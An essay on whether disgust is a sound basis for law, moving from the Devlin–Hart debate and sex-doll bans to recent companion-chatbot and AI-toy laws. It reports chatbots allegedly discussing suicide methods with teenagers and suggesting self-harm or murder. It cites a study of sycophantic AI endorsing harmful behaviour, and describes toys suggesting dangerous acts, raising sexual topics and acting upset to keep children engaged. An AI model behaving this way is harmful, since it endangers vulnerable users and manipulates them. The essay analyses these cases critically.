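In 1957 a British government inquiry, the Wolfenden Committee, recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. It reasoned that some private immorality is "not the law's business". The English judge Patrick Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, attacked that reasoning. (Kate Devlin, who defended sex robots in 2015, is a different writer.)

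Devlin argued that a society is a community of people who share ideas about how to live, and that it falls apart if they stop sharing them. It may therefore use the law to defend its morality, as it does to defend its government against treason. He thought English law already did this. A killer has no defence if his victim asked to die, even though such a killer threatens nobody else. Devlin could explain this only as the law enforcing a moral principle, the sanctity of life.

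Devlin thought a legislator should work out a society's morality by imagining a jury. Conduct counts as immoral on this test if any twelve people would agree, after discussion, that it is. They needn't reason their way to that verdict, because Devlin thought moral judgment was largely a matter of feeling. Judge James used much the same standard when he said that "any right-thinking person" would find an imported childlike doll obscene.

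Devlin agreed that lawmakers would be wrong to act on disgust alone, but he considered deep and genuine disgust "a good indication that the bounds of toleration are being reached". He said lawmakers must also judge calmly that the practice injures society, respect privacy where they can, and move slowly on new moral questions. He warned that indignation may fade within a generation, and that repealing the law would then look like approval.

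Devlin took these limits seriously. In 1965 he publicly joined other senior judges in urging Parliament to adopt the committee's proposal to decriminalise gay sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* cites this to correct later writers, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who have described him as an opponent of decriminalisation. He had earlier given evidence to the committee as a supporter of reform, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. Yet public opinion was very hostile, and even in 1983 only 17% of British people thought gay sex was "not wrong at all". If that much hostility did not reach the limit of toleration, the moderate disgust that people report at adult sex robots falls far short of it.

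Childlike dolls are a stronger candidate for a law based on disgust. Several legislatures have banned them without a vote against, and a petition for the CREEPER Act had 164,000 signatures by March 2018, according to Tiehen's *Virtue Ethics and the CREEPER Act*. But Germany's coalition banned them within a year of a television report, against Devlin's advice that legislators go slowly.

The Oxford legal philosopher Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) by distinguishing positive morality, the rules that a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the principles by which anyone can judge those rules. Some societies have condemned relationships between white and black people and made them illegal, but the condemnation did not make the punishment right. Hart added that if a society devoted itself to persecuting a minority, its disintegration might be better than its survival.

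He also worried about leaving crimes for juries to define. In *Shaw v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had published a directory of prostitutes. One of his offences was conspiring to corrupt public morals, which could cover almost anything a jury thought might lead someone astray, so people could not know in advance what was criminal. The defendant in the Kentucky doll case later made the same complaint.

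*HUL 360* (Burra, 2018), a university course packet, reprints the part of Hart's book that disputes Devlin's evidence. Hart argued that two of Devlin's examples may have other explanations. The rule that consent is no defence to murder may protect people from their own bad decisions, and laws against cruelty to animals may exist because animals suffer. Hart also found no evidence that private sexual immorality destroys societies, and likened the claim to the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He argued that a society survives a change in its sexual morality, much as a country survives a peaceful change of constitution.

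Hart has the stronger argument in this exchange, but he gives up part of Mill's harm principle by allowing the law to protect competent adults from themselves. A government could use the same reasoning to ban a robot that made its owners lonelier, though it would at least need evidence of that effect.

### Kass on what people can't explain

The birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult animal, prompted the best-known defence of disgust. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) expanded a 1997 magazine article that called for a ban on human cloning. Kass, a physician and bioethicist, concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He says nobody can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest,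 even with consent, or of eating human flesh, and that this failure doesn't make the horror suspect.

This view has some merit, because people know many things they can't explain. A native speaker, for example, can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. Kass could argue that Haidt's dumbfounded participants may also have known something they couldn't put into words.

Kass treats widespread revulsion as initial evidence that something is wrong, and puts the burden of argument entirely on those who disagree. This rule would decide the matter against doll owners, who can't prove that dolls are harmless. Kass also needs a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish repugnance. Strength and popularity can't distinguish them, because revulsion at interracial marriage was once both strong and popular.

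Kass also gives several reasons against cloning besides repugnance. He argues that it would be an unethical experiment on the child, would burden the clone with constant comparison to the original, and would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. Repugnance doesn't make these reasons any better, and the case for a ban doesn't need it if they are good.

### Nussbaum and Kahan on whose disgust counts

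Nussbaum's *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) is the most influential attack on disgust as a basis for law. She accepts that emotion can have a place in legal decisions, but according to Metapsychology's review of the book, she wants people to ask whether an emotion is reasonable, and thinks disgust is an unreliable one. The book's cover text, reproduced by Diversity Reading List, says that disgust involves "magical ideas of contamination" and a hope of purity that no human life can satisfy. In her account, disgust is a way of shrinking from one's own animal body, which people make easier by attributing the offensive qualities to others. In *Back Talk*, an interview in The Nation, Nussbaum points to racism, anti-Semitism and the subordination of women, in which people described whole groups as smelly, germ-ridden or excessively bodily.

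Other emotions have bad records too. Fear has helped governments to intern minorities, and anger has driven lynch mobs. *Foul Behavior* (2017), a philosophical defence of disgust, argues that its critics have not shown it to be worse than other moral emotions, and cites research in which people often felt disgust at cheating, dishonesty and exploitation. A list of unjust laws that disgust supported is also a biased sample, because it leaves out any just laws that disgust supported. Nussbaum can answer that she trusts no emotion unchecked. Elsewhere in the Nation interview, *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (2010), she warns that even compassion can lead people to favour their own families.

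Nussbaum's historical claim is harder to defend. Case's *A Lot to Ask* reviews her later book on gay rights, which traces all opposition to those rights to disgust. Nussbaum accepts that people appeal to disgust less openly than before, but says it "has gone underground". If so, an opponent who never mentions disgust may be as disgusted as one who does, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Anyone who attributes the doll bans to disgust has to avoid the same problem.

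The legal scholar Kahan (1998), in *The Anatomy of Disgust in Criminal Law*, argues that liberals should not give up disgust. He begins with two men who killed because homosexuality disgusted them. Kahan thinks the law should direct disgust at the killers rather than banish it, and he reads hate crime laws as an attempt to do this. In his view, if liberals argue only in neutral terms about harm, people who are disgusted by minorities will keep appealing to disgust and meet no equally forceful reply.

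Kahan is right that "harm" doesn't fully describe what makes some crimes bad. A careless driver and a torturer may each cause one death, and most people want a court to say that the torturer's crime is worse. But a court can base that judgment on the torturer's intent, which prosecutors can prove with evidence. Anger at cruelty may also serve the purpose that Kahan assigns to disgust. And disgust at what a person did easily becomes disgust at the person himself, which is a serious risk for doll owners, many of whom admit to an attraction that most people find repellent.

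### Kelly and Plakias on what disgust is for

In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that disgust evolved as a defence against poisons and disease. According to Besong's *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, Kelly concludes from this that disgust should carry no weight when people judge whether something is wrong, and that nobody should use it to motivate moral behaviour.

Disgust protects people from poison best when it also makes them reject some safe food, because refusing a safe meal does little harm and eating a poisonous one can kill. A criminal law that erred in the same way would send harmless people to prison.

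Besong rejects both of Kelly's conclusions. An emotion's origin can't settle the matter alone, since people read well with eyes that did not evolve for reading. It matters more whether disgust is accurate in its present moral uses. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Yuck!* finds that Kelly leaves open how far disgust is *about* its object and how far the object merely causes it. If a person's disgust is about a swindler's dishonesty, the feeling contains a judgment that might be correct, but it contains no such judgment if the swindler only triggers a response that evolved to protect against poison.

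In *The response model of moral disgust*, Alexandra Plakias (2018) defends disgust as a response to broken norms. She thinks it sometimes fits because violations can spread from one person to another and weaken the norm. But she does not treat disgust as evidence that the act was wrong. On this view, a legislator who feels disgust at a doll must still show by other means that using it is wrong.

Bad norms can break down in the same way as good ones. In a segregated town, one interracial marriage might well encourage others. The neighbours' disgust would then be a response to a real threat to the local norm, but the norm should still disappear.

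### Wrongs without victims

Three philosophers offer reasons to object to some sex robots without relying on disgust, proof that anyone gets hurt, or the idea that the robot is a victim. The paper *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* argues that non-consensual sex with a human is wrong because of the human's moral status, which robots lack.

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), John Danaher bases his argument about robots that people use to act out rape or child abuse on two premises. The first is that the criminal law may properly deal with wrongful conduct even if it doesn't harm others. The second is that these acts can be wrongful in that way, because the user either desires the real act or is disturbingly insensitive to what the imitation means. In a blog post about the paper, *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?*, Danaher answers "Maybe" and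 admits to balking at the argument's apparently anti-liberal side.

The second premise can be defended without appealing to disgust. Someone who enjoys a recording of a real assault has a moral failing, whether or not he revolts anybody. The first premise is weaker, because much harmless conduct reveals a bad character. A man who gloats in private over a rival's illness is behaving badly, but nobody would jail him, or the millions of people who commit simulated murders in video games. Danaher's defenders could reply that a player who shoots a character seldom wants to kill, whereas a sex robot's user is really aroused. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on disgust. But it makes the user's desire the offence, which comes close to punishing thoughts.

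*The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (Danaher, 2017) examines the objection that sex robots symbolise something bad, such as the idea that women exist for men's use. The objection combines a claim about what the robots symbolise with a claim that this symbolism has bad effects. The second claim needs evidence, which is still missing.

The symbolic objection depends partly on convention. Herodotus describes Greeks, who burned their dead, and Callatians, who ate theirs. Each group was horrified by the other's custom, although both meant to honour their parents. A female robot could likewise come to mean something different if its design and use changed. The objection is strongest against childlike sex dolls, because it is much harder to imagine a convention under which they would express respect for children.

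Strikwerda (2017), in *Legal and Moral Implications of Child Sex Robots*, objects that sex with childlike robots lacks equality and reciprocity. This objection covers too much, because it applies equally to adult dolls and vibrators. To single out childlike robots, she has to add that they represent someone who could never have been an equal partner. That addition concerns consent and power, so it does not depend on disgust. But she still has to explain why owning a representation of a grave wrong should be a crime when no one has shown that it leads people to commit that wrong.

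In *Robots, rape, and representation* (2017), the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is unethical to design realistic female robots that refuse sex so that the user can act out a rape. He says that such robots may increase the rate of rape, that they express disrespect for women, and that using them this way shows a serious defect of character.

Removing the robot's ability to refuse doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that never refuses represents women as always available, which Monash University's *The future of sex?* describes as a central myth of "rape culture". Sparrow's dilemma also complicates the proposal that regulators should require robots to signal consent clearly. A robot that can say yes must presumably be able to say no, and some users will ignore a refusal. Designers could make the robot shut down after refusing, but a user could still have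 sex with the inert machine.

One way to test whether Sparrow's argument relies on hidden disgust is to change only how disgusting the robot is. If the robot is clean, beautiful and charming, and still refuses sex, his objection is as strong as before. If it is grubby and ugly but looks nothing like a human, the objection largely disappears. This suggests that his argument doesn't depend on disgust. But it shows that a design is unethical, and a legislator needs a further reason to make it illegal. Novels and films also depict rape, sometimes to arouse, and liberal states allow most of them.

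None of these arguments would justify banning sex robots in general. Danaher and colleagues think that a campaign against all sex robots would need a highly conservative view of sex. Even for childlike dolls, reasoning from harm may lead to a narrower law than most legislatures have passed. Chatterjee, a legal scholar, proposes new English offences but would exempt dolls that are pure fantasy creations if their owners made them solely for private use, whereas South Australia can imprison those owners.

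### Interracial marriage, homosexuality and child abuse

Disgust once supported laws against interracial marriage and gay sex. It also accompanies the condemnation of child abuse, and hardly anyone thinks that condemnation is a mistake. People can feel disgust just as sincerely in all three cases, so the feeling can't distinguish them.

| Conduct | Is disgust common? | Do all those involved consent? | Harm to others |
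|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage | It once was | Yes | None |
| Gay sex between adults | It once was | Yes | None |
| Sexual abuse of a child | Yes | No, a child can't | Severe |
| Poisoning a river with an odourless chemical | Less than fear or anger | No | Severe |
| Private use of a childlike doll | Probably, but unmeasured | Only one person takes part | Unknown |

Laws against child abuse should stay even if everyone stopped feeling disgust at it tomorrow, because the child would suffer just as much and still couldn't consent. And if disgust at interracial marriage returned at full strength, the state would still have no justification for stopping two adults who chose to marry.

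However, a claim of harm can justify a law only if the harm is real and the conduct causes it. When Virginia defended its ban on interracial marriage before the US Supreme Court in 1967, its lawyers argued that such marriages were bad for the couples' children. Much of the hardship they had in mind came from other people's prejudice, which the ban reinforced.

American constitutional law has moved toward rejecting disgust as a reason for a law, but has not fully done so. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on gay sex and held that a majority's traditional moral disapproval was not a sufficient reason for it. Cahill (2011) infers that the Court also rejected disgust, since disgust is an extreme form of moral judgment, but acknowledges that lawyers dispute how far the ruling reaches. In 2007, the judges in *Williams v. Morgan* still accepted public morality as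 a reason for a law.

The owner of a childlike doll differs from both an interracial couple and an abuser, because he has no partner whose consent could justify the act and no victim present. Even if nobody knows whether the dolls cause harm, a supporter of the ban can still appeal to dignity. Photographing an unconscious patient, for example, can violate the patient's dignity even if the patient never finds out. That objection concerns a particular person, and it also applies to a doll modelled on a real child. A doll modelled on nobody can offend only the dignity of children as a group. That claim is intelligible, but it needs an argument about what children are owed, because opponents of interracial marriage also believed they were defending the dignity of a group.

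### Can disgust start an inquiry?

Some writers take a position between Kass, who lets disgust shift the burden of proof, and Kelly, who gives it no weight. They treat disgust as a reason to look more closely. The law professor Colb accepts that disgust can help people notice that something bad is going on, but warns against legislating before they have questioned it. Kass himself calls repugnance "some kind of wake-up call" in *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, an interview in The Aquila Report. That is a more modest claim than his rule about the burden of proof, because people who look more closely may find nothing wrong.

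Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, proposes that disgust works as a moral rule of thumb. Rules of thumb tend to work well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, so people should check their disgust at something like a talking robot. They may be able to do so, since Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable* argues that people can learn more control over when and how they feel disgust, although they can't fulfill its defenders' hope of training themselves to feel it at the right things.

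But an inquiry that begins in disgust is rarely neutral. Disgust affects which products get investigated, so an equally dangerous product that looks ordinary may escape attention. It may also make a product seem riskier, as Scott and colleagues suspected with modified food, so that weak evidence of danger looks stronger than it is. Witnesses who would defend the product may stay away. Investigators may also ask for proof that a product is safe while accepting a plausible story that it is dangerous, as the NSPCC did when it supported the British bill.

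Investigators can correct some of this bias by deciding before they start what evidence would count for and against a ban, and by holding both sides to the same standard. They can also ask whether they would restrict a product that carried the same risks but disgusted no one. People can be fair despite their disgust. Wineke Smid, for example, found the use of childlike dolls disgusting and still argued against banning them.

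The Wolfenden Committee did something similar on a larger scale. Its members, as Devlin read them, took for granted that homosexuality was immoral, and most people in the country abhorred it, but they voted 12 to 1 to decriminalise it in private. They had three years and no bill waiting for their approval, whereas the experts who criticised Germany's doll clause had a single hearing. Even so, Parliament took another ten years to change the law in England and Wales, and until then men could still go to prison.

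## Are laws on companion AI a response to harm or to disgust?

Governments have regulated companion chatbots within a few years of their becoming popular, far faster than Parliament acted on the Wolfenden report. China's measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. In the United States, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sees the bills as the latest case of a reflex to "protect the children" from new technology. Sponsors of the bills respond that some children have died after confiding in chatbots.

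The sponsors of companion AI laws have a strong case for making chatbots respond properly to a suicidal user, and a weaker one for some of the bans. They also have better evidence than the legislators who banned childlike dolls had. Millions of people use chatbots, and each conversation leaves a written record, so a grieving parent or a court can read what the chatbot wrote.

### What the rules require

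| Measure | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against Replika (2023) and fine (2025) | Users in Italy | A legal basis for using personal data; working age checks | €5 million fine, which the company appealed |
| New York's companion law (2025) | All users | Notices that the companion isn't human; a suicide protocol | In force since 5 November 2025 |
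| California's SB 243 (2025) | All users, with extra duties for known minors | A suicide protocol; notices; limits on sexual content for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Mainly minors | No AI companions for minors; age checks | A bill, which passed a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| New York's law on chatbot features (2026) | Under-18s | No simulated relationships, sexual content or promotion of self-harm | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
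| New York's chatbot toy ban (2026) | Children aged 12 and under | No making or selling of the toys for five years | Signed on 24 November; starts after 90 days |

Italy acted first. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company behind Replika to suspend the service there because of specific risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Replika, launched in 2017, lets people create a virtual friend to serve as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor.

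The Garante imposed the later fine over data and age checks, according to *AI*, its press release from May 2025. The developer, Luka, had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors but had no way of checking anyone's age, and the Garante found the checks it added later deficient too. The press release doesn't list the romantic role among the violations, so Luka could apparently have complied and still offered adults a virtual lover.

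New York passed its first companion law as part of the state budget. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). They also need a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that the notices go to users of every age and that a violation can cost up to $15,000 a day. The fines help pay for suicide prevention, WSHU (2025) reported.

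California's SB 243 has similar duties and adds some for minors. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone without a suicide protocol, and they must publish the protocol's details. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The final votes were 33–3 and 59–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

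The GUARD Act, a federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously. A newer, narrower federal bill would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging children in romantic interactions, according to *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (News 12, 2026).

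New York's second law falls between the two approaches, leaving chatbots available to minors but forbidding certain features. Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that a chatbot may not claim to have human emotions, claim a personal, romantic or professional relationship with a child, or ask unprompted emotional questions. The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data.

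### The deaths of young users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods and had turned from a homework helper into a "suicide coach". In an earlier lawsuit, the mother of a 17-year-old boy with autism said that companions on Character.AI had raised with him the idea of cutting himself, and that one had suggested murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' limits on screen time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, cites both cases. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes a Colorado girl, Juliana, who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

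In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits involving minors, including some about deaths, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death. Politicians have sometimes presented the cause as established anyway. When California's legislature passed a bill named after Adam Raine, the sponsors' announcement said that he had died "after coaching by ChatGPT", a claim his parents' lawsuit set out to prove.

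Individual deaths can't show how much chatbots add to the number of suicides. In the Common Sense Media survey, 52% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used AI companions regularly, according to Yanes. With so many users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose 10 million teenagers used them and 5 in every 100,000 would have died by suicide that year anyway. About 500 users would then die, and many of them would have talked to chatbots about their despair, because unhappy people often talk about how they feel.

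The transcripts are still good evidence for a narrower claim, that chatbots have failed particular users. If a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to die, and it discusses methods instead of sending him to a crisis line, it has failed whether or not it caused his despair. A pharmacist who sold a lethal dose to an obviously suicidal customer would be at fault in the same way. Legislators can therefore easily justify a suicide protocol without knowing whether companion chatbots make teenagers more suicidal on average. Lawmakers who wanted to ban childlike dolls had no comparable evidence of a specific moment when a doll failed its owner.

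The protocols may not work well. A chatbot could miss a hint of suicidal thoughts, or refer people to a hotline so often that they learn to ignore the referrals. From July 2027, operators in California must report how many referrals they make, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Those figures will show how often the protocol operates, but not how many of the people referred called the hotline or stayed alive because of it.

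### Loneliness and flattery

Evidence that companions make people lonely is much weaker. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. An advocacy group told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that the study had linked heavy use with more loneliness and emotional dependence and less socialising. That is correct, but the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot (text or voice) and the type of conversation. Participants chose how much to chat beyond a daily minimum, so those who were already lonelier may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether they would have been less lonely without one.

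Comparisons between randomly assigned groups had more mixed results. People who used a voice chatbot initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. Conversations about personal matters slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, yet tended to reduce dependence on the chatbot. Neither result supports a simple rule that more humanlike or intimate chatbots do more harm.

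Researchers have experimental evidence of a different danger, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again, so a company that removes the flattery may lose customers.

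This result is more useful to a regulator than a correlation with loneliness because it identifies a feature that a company can change. It doesn't show that months of flattery will isolate a teenager from friends, which would take a longer study to establish.

The benefits are also uncertain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee accepts that chatbots can improve social skills and ease loneliness. It also quotes a report in which OpenAI said that relationships with its model might help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. Yanes cites a Rand study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some of them presumably had nobody else to ask at the time, and a law that stops chatbots from talking about feelings could leave them with less help.

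### Crisis duties and banned relationships

Even if the rules aimed at a known failure turn out to be useless, they burden users very little. A notice that a companion isn't human takes a second to read, and a referral to a hotline doesn't stop anyone from continuing the conversation.

Banning a kind of relationship has greater drawbacks. As introduced, the New York State Senate's bill on features, *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), classed it as unsafe for a chatbot to present itself as a minor's friend, coach or counsellor, as well as a romantic partner. It would also have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I", offering an opinion, or using personal information the user had given it more than twelve hours earlier. The limit on personal information could prevent manipulation, but it could also stop a chatbot from taking into account that a child had mentioned self-harm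 the day before.

Legislators later revised the bill. The final version bans personal opinions, flattery and any implied relationship or authority, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The Business Council of New York State had complained in May that the bill would in effect keep minors away from increasingly essential tools, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported. The council has an obvious interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. A teenager who asks a chatbot to act as a debating opponent or a French waiter wants it to play a character, and nobody has shown that this is harmful.

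These bans treat humanlike behaviour as the danger. This is a reasonable hypothesis because people probably become attached more easily to something that claims to have feelings. But the evidence supports some bans better than others. A rule against flattery addresses an effect that researchers have measured, but no study described here tested whether a chatbot that says "I" is worse for a child than one that doesn't.

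California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced the same choice in 2025. SB 243 reached his desk together with AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Legislators had already dropped several provisions to meet objections, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but vetoed it because its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. Despite his revulsion, he considered whether a less restrictive law would do, and he signed SB 243.

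The veto also led to a more detailed bill. In 2026 legislators passed Adam's Law by 39–0 and 64–4 and sent it to Newsom, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The bill would require companies to assess risks before releasing a new companion, provide crisis support inside the app, and undergo independent audits. Companies would also be liable if they failed to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, romantic role play, excessive praise, and messages that isolate a child from family and friends. Unlike a ban, the bill would let companies offer companions if they can make them safe.

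Age checks are less intrusive than a ban for the children they admit, but more intrusive for adults, who must prove they are adults. New York requires operators to offer at least one method that does not rely solely on a government ID. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates have criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

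### Did sex draw attention first?

In the United States, legislators largely responded to dependence and suicide before they moved to restrict sexual chatbots. If disgust had driven these laws, one might expect the opposite order.

According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2025), the sponsors of SB 243 introduced it in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine's death. The lawsuit over the 17-year-old with autism had made the news a month before the bill was introduced. On 14 August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the Raine lawsuit followed twelve days later. The Reuters report and the Raine lawsuit brought the bill more attention, but they came too late to have prompted it.

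The contents of the early laws also suggest a response to harm more than to disgust. New York's companion law requires a suicide protocol and notices, and has no separate rule on sex or romance. SB 243 restricts sexual content, but its rules on suicide are stricter. A company without a suicide protocol can't offer a companion to anyone, while the sexual restriction requires only reasonable measures and applies only to users whom the company knows to be minors. That restriction covers only visual sexual material and direct suggestions that a minor should have sex, so a chatbot could apparently write an explicit story with a 14-year-old user without breaking it.

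Sexual content became the main subject only with SB 300, a bill by the same senator, Steve Padilla. It would require operators to prevent sexually explicit material, not just take reasonable measures to do so. The Judiciary Committee's analysis mentions the Meta documents, sexually explicit companions from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's plan to allow erotica. Industry groups complained that nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked, and the hearing took place twelve days after that law came into force. The Senate still passed the bill 38–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

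The speed and the unanimous vote resemble the doll bans. But Padilla had a reason that doesn't depend on disgust, since his own law had left out written material. Sexual content is also easier to define than dependence. Californian legislators could borrow a definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal law, but they had to write their own definition of "excessively sycophantic", which they defined as flattery likely to substantially impair a user's choices. A legislator who cared equally about both dangers would probably still find it easier to pass a strict rule on sex.

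Some campaigners treat sexual content and dependence as one danger. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said it targeted the most harmful features, "including erotica and addictive engagement", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The two can go together, since a sexual relationship may keep a user coming back. But a chatbot can also make a child dependent without mentioning sex, and a law that removed only the erotica would not prevent that.

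The strongest evidence that disgust does not drive these laws is how they treat adults. California's Senate committee quoted researchers who had analysed a million ChatGPT conversations and found that sexual role play was the second most common use. Many legislators must have found that distasteful, yet neither California law stops an adult from having a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. New York's laws don't either, and the GUARD Act would bar companions only for minors. SB 300 would not prevent OpenAI from offering erotica to verified adults, as the company had planned. By contrast, legislators who banned childlike dolls made it a crime for an adult to own one in private.

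### New York's ban on chatbot toys

The toy ban looks more like a reaction to an idea than to harm. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who wrote it, said while drafting the bill that there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear or Barbie should contain a chatbot, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026). He has repeatedly compared the toys to the television series *The Twilight Zone*, which featured a living doll in 1963. His remarks express horror more than disgust, but horror has the same weakness as a reason for a ban, because a toy can be uncanny without being dangerous.

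Gounardes made a fuller case after the June vote. His statement, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), says that children under five cannot tell an AI from a human. It also reports a test of Miko, a small robot that sells for less than $150. When the tester posed as a child who liked jumping from high places, Miko suggested a roof and a window and added a reminder to be safe. In February, two US senators had found a public website that exposed thousands of items of data about Miko's conversations with particular children.

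The statement also includes weaker material. It reports that nearly two-thirds of parents worry the toys will reduce time with family and friends, but this doesn't show that the toys have that effect.

More evidence appeared in November, after legislators had voted but before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, found that some toys discussed sexually explicit topics, told children where to look for matches, or acted upset when a child had to leave (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The safety limits weakened as conversations grew longer. Acting upset is manipulative whatever the toy looks like, and would probably work better on a four-year-old than on an adult.

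All of this shows that particular toys were badly made, but a ban on every chatbot toy assumes that no manufacturer could make a safe one. The law could instead have required toys to pass a safety test before they were sold. Legislators might answer that nobody yet has a reliable test, and that a toddler gains little from talking to a machine. The second reason is weaker for a ban on chatbots for teenagers, some of whom rely on them for schoolwork or advice.

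The age limit is harder to defend. The claim about telling humans from machines concerns children under five, while the ban covers toys for children up to 12. A company could offer a 12-year-old a chatbot on a phone if it removed the features that New York's other law forbids, yet the same software would be illegal in a toy. The physical form may matter to a small child who sleeps beside a talking bear, but that reason is much less convincing for a 12-year-old.

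The ban expires after five years and comes with a study by several state agencies, two features that none of the doll laws compared earlier seems to have. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the toy bill as Gounardes introduced it, gave the agencies four years to report on the toys' educational value and how well parental controls work, as well as on dependence and other dangers. Legislators would then have about a year to read the findings before the ban lapsed. A legislature that simply wanted to get rid of a repellent product would have no reason to study its possible benefits or let the ban expire.

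New York's agencies will have the practical problem of studying toys that no one may sell in their own state. They can use data from elsewhere, but California's Senate passed a similar bill and members of Congress introduced a federal one, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. If enough places copied the ban, researchers would find few children who use the toys, much as sex doll bans have made doll owners harder to recruit.

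### Testing each rule for disgust

Officials expressed less revulsion about chatbots than about dolls, and they nearly always named a victim. With victims' families in the room, Hawley said that no profit could justify "the destruction of our families" (Medill, 2026). Hochul objected that toys were "saying harmful things". Gounardes's first remark comes closest to pure revulsion, and Newsom used the word "abhorrent" in a veto. The Garante's press release on Replika contains no language of revulsion.

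The quality of the evidence varied more. Italy blocked Replika before investigating it, which is defensible when a regulator suspects a danger to children, and the investigation confirmed the violations. California's committees cited experiments, but also an advocacy group's summary of a correlation. The Senate committee that approved the GUARD Act heard testimonials from bereaved parents. Their accounts are important, but parents whose children were unharmed or helped by a chatbot had no reason to testify. Evidence from bereaved families alone therefore has the same selection bias as evidence about dolls from police searches.

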